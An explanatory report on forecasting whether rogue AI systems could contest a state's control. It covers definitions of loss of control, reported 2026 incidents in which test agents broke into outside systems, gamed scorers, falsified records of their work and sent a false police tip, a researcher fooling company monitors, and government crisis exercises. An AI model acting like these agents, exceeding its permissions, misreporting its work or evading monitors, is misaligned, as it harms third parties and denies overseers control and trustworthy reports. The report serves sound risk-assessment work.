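# Forecasting whether rogue AI systems could contest state control: scenario methods and base rates

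## What exactly is being forecast?

A rogue AI system is one that pursues a course of action while no person or organisation can direct or stop it. Researchers and government planners have begun to ask how such systems would fare against a state, and in particular whether they could sustain opposition that the state fails to suppress. They draw on crisis exercises, written scenarios, expert forecasts, past incidents and historical comparisons. Most of the comparisons are with insurgencies, which are sustained, organised and violent attempts by non-state groups to weaken or replace a government's control.

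The question is whether AI systems that nobody controls will keep a government from running some part of its territory, infrastructure or public functions for a sustained period while the government is trying to take that part back. Each forecast names a country and a deadline. As of December 2026 this has not happened anywhere, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of open problems, describes assessing such risks as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

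### State control, and contesting it without winning

A state controls a country to the extent that its decisions take effect there. Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory, but force is only one part of control. State control here means effective authority over territory (officials can enter every district and their orders hold there), over force (soldiers and police obey the government and no rival can overpower them), over infrastructure such as power, water, communications and payments, and over public functions such as collecting taxes, holding trials and paying pensions. It does not depend on legal title. A ministry that owns a power grid does not effectively control it if its engineers cannot get back into the control software.

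Control also has levels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. A regional water authority can lose control of its pumps while the national government keeps control of the country. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. If a rogue system corrupts a grid's commands every time engineers restore them, the government has lost control of the electricity supply, even if the system never runs the grid itself.

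Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, makes a similar distinction between "parallel" insurgencies, which weaken the state while building a replacement, and "sequential" ones, which concentrate on wrecking the existing order and leave its replacement for later. Mao's communists are his clearest parallel case, and the Iraqi insurgency is his sequential example. Metz argues that loose networks of cells are harder to eradicate than rebel proto-states but have difficulty gathering enough power to replace a government. An opponent can therefore be very hard to remove and still have little prospect of ruling. State control is contested in this middle position, where an opponent denies the state something it needs but nobody has taken the state's place. The scale of the damage does not determine whether control is contested. A storm can black out a province for weeks without contesting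 control, because no opponent is working against the repair crews.

### Four different things

Discussions of "rogue AI" mix at least four things: unsanctioned actions by AI systems, rogue AI systems, people who use AI to seize power, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI. The forecast covers only rogue AI systems. Unsanctioned actions are still relevant evidence, because a system can become rogue through one that nobody manages to stop.

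An unsanctioned action is something an AI system does that its operator did not authorise, whether or not the operator can still stop it. An agent takes one when it gets round a blocked website to finish its task, as AI systems did in several incidents in 2026. Usually the incident ends when someone closes the session. A system is rogue if it carries on and nobody can close the session.

This test does not depend on whether a system is harmful. By contrast, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an older blog post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a "potentially rogue" AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. That definition would include a dangerous model locked inside its developer's data centre but exclude a harmless program that copies itself from server to server beyond anyone's reach. The copying program is more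 relevant to a forecast about state control, because a government that cannot remove a harmless program may not be able to remove a harmful one.

A person who uses AI to seize power presents a different problem. A general might run a coup with AI-guided drones and AI surveillance, and might do more damage than any rogue system could. But a human is still giving the orders, and a state can arrest, deter or bargain with that person. Model theft also belongs in this category, because a thief who runs a stolen model on a private server can still switch it off, even though the developer no longer controls that copy. The relevant evidence for these cases concerns armies, factions and the loyalty of officials.

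A human attack can become a rogue AI incident while it is under way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good. The system is a weapon while such a person can recall it and counts as rogue once nobody can, whoever released it and for whatever reason. Deliberate release is a realistic possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can act with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. A system with human helpers still counts as rogue if they can neither direct nor stop it.

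The remaining case is a gradual handover of decisions to AI. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes three ways this could happen: organisations may automate people out of decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may select the options people see. He warns that there may be no clear moment when people lose their say. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) therefore recommends that organisations track how many humans remain in the groups whose votes settle a matter, and whether human decision-making could still be restored. Gradual handover may be the more likely danger, but evidence about insurgencies, crackdowns and shutdowns is of little help in forecasting it. It involves no open conflict, because ministries adopt the systems willingly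 and nobody tries to remove them.

### Published definitions of loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer constrain it or reverse what it does. Published definitions roughly agree on this but differ on how severe the situation must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several definitions and found no consensus. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has one of the loosest, which lists behaviour contrary to instructions and operation beyond the intended scope. Read literally, it covers an unsanctioned action that the operator can stop immediately.

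*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, uses a stricter definition: human oversight must fail to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition leaves open how much constraint is adequate, and the report notes that industry safety frameworks contain no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets a more precise test: the system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. The report's warning scale runs from level 0 to level 5. Levels 1 to 4 grade observed behaviour,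 from laboratory findings to widespread incidents with measurable harm, while failed control mechanisms, ineffective countermeasures and large-scale harm all fall into level 5. The scale may work well for early warning, but it cannot distinguish an escaped system that does great damage for a week from one that holds out against a government for a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses an even stricter definition, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Its discussion covers active loss of control and largely leaves passive loss of control, through over-reliance on AI, to another chapter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* has a similar definition ("no clear path to regaining control") but includes passive loss of control. Two experts who give a probability for "loss of control" may therefore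 have different events in mind, even if each has read a careful definition.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on the phrase about cost by separating incidents from which recovery is possible at extreme cost from those where it is impossible. He divides the recoverable incidents into adversarial ones, in which a system works against the people trying to control it, and accidental ones. The accidental class includes over-dependence on AI, which belongs with the gradual handover, and swarms of agents that interact too fast for human oversight and drain power or money before anyone can intervene. Such a swarm could count as rogue without having a plan. It would probably not last, because he says accidental dynamics stop when someone breaks the connections between the systems, whereas an adversarial system adapts.

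Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control rather than a single threshold: "deviation" for events that cause some harm and are easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. Because their scale measures harm to people and the economy, a state's control over its country needs a separate set of stages.

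### Four stages

| Stage | What has to be true | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | An AI system runs where its operator cannot stop it | A freight company's scheduling agent copies itself to servers that it has rented abroad under a false name. The company revokes every password, and the copy runs on. |
| Persistence | Escaped systems keep running for months although authorities are trying to remove them | Police in six countries seize servers every week for five months. New copies keep appearing, and online fraud pays for them. |
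| Contest | The systems deny a state effective control of some territory, infrastructure or function for a sustained period | Copies inside the software of a country's ports lock the harbour staff out each time they get back in. For four months the government cannot decide which ships unload. |
| Displacement | The systems replace the state as the authority that prevails | Ports, banks and power stations follow the systems' instructions and ignore the cabinet's. Army units that need fuel do the same. |

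Each stage in the table presupposes the one above it, so the probability can only stay level or fall from one row to the next, and it can fall steeply. A forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance of an escape in a certain country by the end of 2030 and think that one escape in a hundred would lead to contest. That forecaster could truthfully report either "10 per cent" or "one in a thousand", and a reader can't interpret either number without knowing which stage it refers to.

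The forecast period matters as much, because a constant risk of 1 per cent a year comes to just under 10 per cent over ten years and about 22 per cent over twenty-five. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a five per cent probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to act, but it doesn't specify a period or a country. That may be fine as an appeal for attention, but nobody could later check whether five per cent was right. "Sustained" also needs a defined length, such as ninety days.

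A forecast also has to specify which state's control is at stake. If each of 190 states independently ran a 0.1 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would be affected would be about 17 per cent. The risks are not really independent, because copies cross borders. This shared exposure would lower the chance that at least one state is affected, but make it likelier that several are affected together. States also differ in what they can lose and what they can do about it. Metz expects future insurgencies to pose the greatest threat to countries that depend on global connectivity but lack the means to eradicate the insurgents. The location of compute, meaning the processors AI systems run on and their power and connections, also matters. A system can run on compute in one country and paralyse the ports of another, and Gruetzemacher notes that a response may then require either coordination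 or a violation of a state's sovereignty.

### Methods for an event without precedent

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. The direct record of AI agents is too short to give a useful rate. Three years of widespread use have produced no contest with a state, but if each year is an independent trial, an annual probability as high as 63 per cent would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of that record. Forecasters therefore borrow a class that resembles the new case in some respect, such as insurgencies or self-spreading computer programs. Their choice can change the rate considerably. For example, survival will look rarer in a count of every group that ever took up arms than in a count of those that grew large enough to enter a database. A base rate can give forecasters a starting figure and make explicit what they think the new case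 is like.

A scenario is a written account of how events might unfold. It is not based on how often such events have happened, and adding detail makes it more vivid but less probable, because more things have to come true. Scenarios are useful because they produce a list of conditions that researchers can check. For example, if a scenario requires an escaped system to rent servers for months without passing an identity check, researchers can investigate whether that is feasible.

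In a crisis exercise, participants play officials who must decide how to respond to a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for ten to sixteen participants, who in these runs played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first confront a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in game time they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. The agents' reach extends to the control systems of water and power supplies, which would count as contest if it lasted. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials acted as Cabinet members. The designers write the attack into the script, so an exercise cannot show how likely an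 escape is. It can show what officials would want to know and which powers they would try to use, which is relevant because persistence and contest both depend on how the state responds. Smith and colleagues recommend gaming for problems like this one, where analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists or practised forecasters. It can use the Delphi method, a common way of gathering expert opinion in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires and moves towards a consensus. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran an online Delphi with 24 US-based experts to find the most promising measures against catastrophes that include loss of human control. Elicitation can draw on unwritten knowledge,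 and it yields a probability for a particular stage, period and state if the question specifies all three. Nobody can yet score these probabilities against outcomes, but the same people's record on resolved questions gives some idea of how far to trust their estimates.

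## What have AI systems already done without permission?

In 2026 AI agents broke into companies' computers, sent a false tip to a police department and tried to slip malicious code into public software, all without approval. None of these unsanctioned actions reached escape, the first of the four stages. As far as the published accounts show, the operators could still shut the agents down once they noticed what was happening, but some took days to notice and others took months.

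### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many agents got round both restrictions, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI traces most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

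Hugging Face's timeline, relayed in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, starts on 9 July and covers about four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. An alert exposed the agents at OpenAI on 19 July, and OpenAI's investigators connected them to Hugging Face a day later. Between the cutoff and the alert, agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

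OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first unauthorised note for other agents on 12 May, 68 days before the alert, and by late May an internal team had seen the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The staff who dealt with the crash did not know how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs.

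METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done, all on a small scale.

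The review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. There was so much material that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

On the four stages, the intrusion stops just short of escape. OpenAI hosted the model that the agents ran on, and its staff were able to end the test runs, which they began doing on 19 July. OpenAI describes no case of an agent copying the model's weights, the file of learned numbers needed to run it anywhere else. An agent with access to someone else's server still depends on the computers that hold the weights.

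### Other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later, much larger search that found further activity. One model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error.

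On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Meta has also reported breaches. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

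On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder set of actions by Claude, some of them on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most cases Claude got around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. It ran commands on a university's server to complete a calculation, submitted a real government form and obtained public data without paying the fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

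One of Anthropic's smaller models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. The department's filter marked it as spam. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*). According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also interfered with government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

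Some of the targets belonged to governments, but that does not bring these events closer to a contest for state control. No agency is known to have lost the use of a service. The White House said that Anthropic had reported the activity as over (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to establish what agents could have done if they had set out to run in secret, which incidents alone do not show. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

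METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is a lower bar than escape, because a company that discovers such a deployment may be able to end it within minutes. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) specifies that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

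Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when success was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

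To test whether an AI would have the opportunity to misbehave, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because companies can monitor their written reasoning.

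Each of the four companies could make redactions, and could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR says it sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly to preserve its working relationships. These conditions could have softened the findings, but they are unlikely to have produced the conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible, because no participant had an interest in seeing that published.

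The July intrusion fits both parts of METR's conclusion. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without OpenAI's knowledge, but the activity ended once OpenAI investigated. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned a second exercise for late 2026, but had not published one by 5 December. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a single company and a different risk, the automation of AI research. The four-company finding therefore describes models almost nine months old.

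### Tests of component abilities

An AI system that escaped and stayed free would need to combine the abilities to break into computers, copy itself, find compute to run on and avoid discovery. Researchers mostly test these abilities one at a time.

AI systems' ability to break into computer networks has advanced fastest. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. On 1 December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better defended network with no deliberately added weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack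 AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in twelve tries are statistically hard to square with a true success rate below about 78 per cent, so chance is not the main reason for caution. The test conditions matter more:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
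- A setup error let the models begin with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services on which most organisations rely.
- The models had one narrow goal, and AISI kept the internet off.

The second condition limits the test's value for forecasting, because persistence depends on surviving attempts at removal and nobody in the test tried to remove anything. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. In a test on real software and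 hardware, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it left most medium and hard challenges unsolved and completed none in the top category.

Evidence on self-replication, which requires a system to obtain its own weights, get access to suitable processors and start a working copy on them, is more limited. AISI's review of two years of testing, which Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covered in December 2025, found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions. It also found no harmful behaviour that arose spontaneously, but that finding no longer holds after the institute's own July incident. The agents in that incident acted on outside systems, which an agent can do without being able to copy itself.

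An agent built on a model with downloadable weights can copy itself without first stealing the weights. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. After that, the difficulty of escape will depend less on how well developers guard their weights and more on whether a system can obtain and keep compute.

### Why the counts are not yet rates

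Two of the 2026 disclosures give very different rates of agents acting without permission. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000 runs (Fortune, 2026). AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is about one in 12, nearly 4,000 times as high. The rates are not directly comparable, because the two organisations used different tasks and partly different models. Anthropic also looked only for unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned action of any kind on the internet. Neither figure measures how often agents do such things in an office.

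For most other incidents the number of runs is unknown. It is also unclear what to count, since the Hugging Face intrusion could be one incident, 700 agents or about 17,600 recorded actions. The agents recruited one another, so they were not independent trials, and dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched would give a misleading rate of a few per cent. If the first agent to set up a message board had failed, the number of agents involved might have been close to zero.

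Reporting is also selective. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had made an incident public, and a company that does not search has nothing to report. The cluster of disclosures between July and October therefore reflects increased searching as well as any change in the agents' behaviour. In October US officials began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, which could raise the count again even if agents behave better. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing at which METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for wider public reporting of incidents.

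Most of the serious cases also come from tests that encourage such behaviour. In hacking tests, testers instruct agents to break into systems and often remove safeguards to see what the models can do. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software setup of its public product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Cheating is common in this setting. All five models that AISI checked for it on hacking tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

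The true rate is not necessarily lower than the reported one. Testers keep transcripts and can search them later, whereas an agent at work in an ordinary company may leave records that nobody reads. For now, how long operators take to notice incidents is better documented than how often they happen. Operators noticed the Hugging Face campaign ten days after it started and the police tip after 72 days. Both cases were eventually found, so these figures probably understate how long an unsanctioned process can go on.

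### Is "rogue" the right word?

The Senate hearing where Painter testified had "Rogue AI" in its title, and many news reports use the same phrase. Critics object that it portrays software doing its job badly as rebellious. The Next Web stresses that Anthropic's models did not decide to break out, since the test environment had wrongly presented the real internet as a simulation. Fortune (2026) makes a similar case about OpenAI's agents, which were trying to pass a test. It quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

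On present evidence, the objection is right about motive, but the records show that the agents were less innocent than it suggests. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. At OpenAI, some agents recorded that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway, while others refused.

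Motive matters less to a forecast about state control than either side of this dispute assumes. The 2026 agents were not rogue, because their operators could still end the runs. But a system can escape anyone's control without wanting to rebel. Computer worms, which have no motives, have spread for years, and an agent's designers give it a reason to keep running when they give it a task to finish. Most of the ExploitGym agents already had the answer to their task but went on for days because they expected the scorer to reject it. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

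Motive affects the later stages. An agent whose only goal is to finish a test has no reason to continue once the test is over, and little reason to prepare for a government's countermeasures. Contesting state control would probably require either a goal with no natural end or a task that the state's actions obstruct. The lack of known attempts to gain long-term power is therefore more reassuring about the risk of contest than about the risk of escape.

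### Watching for further signs

Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning for dangers that are rare and build up in stages. Western analysts used it during the Cold War to watch for a surprise attack. They worked out in advance what an army would have to do before invading, such as moving fuel forward and cancelling leave, and then checked continuously whether any of it was happening. An indicator is a step they expect to see, and an indication is evidence that someone has taken it. The method does not need a base rate, which makes it attractive for forecasting rogue AI, but it needs a record of what is normal, because armies also move fuel for exercises.

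Applied to AI systems, the list would follow the stages:

| Stage | Sign to watch for | Who would see it first | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before escape | Agents use forbidden channels or other people's credentials | Developers and testers | Repeated cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI |
| Escape | An agent copies model weights out, or obtains compute that its operator cannot switch off | Developers and cloud companies | Not reported in any of the incidents above |
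| Persistence | The same activity returns after a clean-up | Security teams and police | A small precursor: OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on the day OpenAI finished its repairs |
| Contest | Staff of a public service repeatedly fail to regain control of its software | Utilities and ministries | Not reported in any of the incidents above |

The precursor in the third row is weaker than it looks, because the new agents came from tests that OpenAI itself had restarted, and escaped systems would have to supply new agents themselves.

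Some warning signs are easier to falsify than others. OpenAI's agents researched ways of altering their own transcripts, so a warning system that relied only on transcripts would be unreliable. Unusual credential use and data transfers triggered the alerts that exposed the OpenAI and AISI incidents. But transcripts are still valuable. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

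False alarms are the other difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, a search of 481 million would produce about 48,000 false alarms, and staff would have to find a handful of real cases among them. Warning systems reduce false alarms by requiring several independent signs before raising the alert level, which slows the response. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale from 0 to 5 could supply the alert levels, but someone would still have to decide what evidence justifies each step up. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

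A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI had the relevant observations in May, but they did not reach the people who were deciding in July whether to resume testing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic has gone further in one respect. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Each arrangement covers only that company's systems. An agent that moved from a developer to a cloud provider in another country would leave part of the evidence with each, and both might fail to recognise it as a warning.

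## What do government crisis exercises show?

When a warning reaches a government, officials have to choose a response, perhaps before they know who or what is behind the danger. Crisis exercises put people in that position for a few hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that comes close to a contest between rogue AI systems and a state.

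### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND calls its exercise format "the Day After". *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), a critical history of such exercises, traces the method to the early 1990s and the phrase to a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Players enter a crisis that has already begun, decide what to do, learn how the crisis develops and then reconsider their first choices. In some runs they also "backcast", working backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. RAND expects the US government to set much of its policy on advanced AI in response to crises, and uses the exercises to find out what to prepare.

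RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the most senior officials below the president. Each player represented the interests of an assigned post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, an expert briefed the committee, and imaginary staffs supplied courses of action. RAND set the story only 12 to 18 months ahead, so apart from the attack, the world was much as the players knew it.

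In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and similar attacks have hit other countries. RAND asked the players to say who they thought was responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through digital systems worldwide. The agents have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives. The players had to reconsider their earlier recommendations and decide what to do next.

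Current or former government officials, including several who had held very senior posts, filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

### Why the culprit decided the strategy

Players discussed attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) in every run, as RAND had asked them to. Their answers led to incompatible strategies, which is a more informative result.

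Players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI system, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents could spread further. A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the committee had to decide whom to blame before it could choose a strategy. Terrorists and rogue AI call for some of the same diplomacy, so those two responses conflict less with each other than with the response to a Chinese attack.

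As an invented example, suppose there are only two suspects, China and a rogue AI system, and that the right response adds no damage. Mobilising against China when a rogue system is to blame causes 100 units of damage, and cooperating with China when China is to blame causes 50. If *p* is the probability that a rogue system is responsible, the expected damage is 100*p* from mobilising and 50(1 − *p*) from cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. At *p* = 0.4, its expected damage is still 30, all of which reliable attribution would prevent. In a real crisis, officials would have to guess the damage from each mistake as well as *p*, and investigating would give the agents more time to spread.

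The week of uncertainty in RAND's script is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI connected its own agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face seven days after Hugging Face had cut the intruders off. OpenAI had the agents' records to search, whereas investigators pursuing an escaped system might not even know which company had built it.

The script is less realistic when, in the second turn, the committee receives confirmation that uncontrolled agents are to blame. Real evidence might stay ambiguous for months. A government that had launched the agents deliberately could claim to have lost control of them, and other governments might not believe one that really had lost control. Players saw part of this difficulty, as they wanted to know where the agents came from and whether the attack was an accident.

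The players also looked for "no-regret" options, which make sense whoever is responsible. These were to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even these options have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre interrupts every service that runs there, and the players did not know how much economic and social harm their emergency measures would do. They were still inclined to accept disruption, because uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

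RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* also describes slow attribution, in a related series of seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In these games, China exploits American grievances about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. This is weak confirmation, because the same organisation designed both scenarios and built the ambiguity into them. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals exploit a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. Officials spent their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and attribution was not among the issues that dominated discussion. How much attribution matters in an exercise therefore depends partly on what the designers withhold from the players.

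### What the players found missing

Many of RAND's players thought existing US capabilities would be insufficient. Some gaps concerned the machines under attack, and others concerned information and diplomacy.

| Missing capability | What the players said about it |
|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems | The government would need the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign. Switches might have to be physical, in case the software was compromised. |
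| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Most of the expertise is in private companies, and the government depends on network owners for information. |
| Ways to deter other states | A hostile government might take advantage of the crisis. |
| Counterattack on the agents | Nobody was sure how to do it. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons. |
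| Secure communications | The agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. |
| Backups for finance, food, health care and other essential systems | The existing systems might be too badly compromised to recover easily. |
| A private channel to China about rogue AI | The two governments would need to set it up before a crisis. |

The number of runs in which players raised a gap is a poor guide to its importance. Players raised shutdown, counterattack, backups and the channel to China in all four runs, and secure communications in only one. Yet a government that cannot reach power companies or foreign ministries cannot coordinate any of the other measures.

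Players also asked for plans, including rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. In every run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the attack, which conflicts with a broad shutdown because the work needs data centres. In the two runs where players discussed public messaging, some thought the threat might justify asking citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for recovery.

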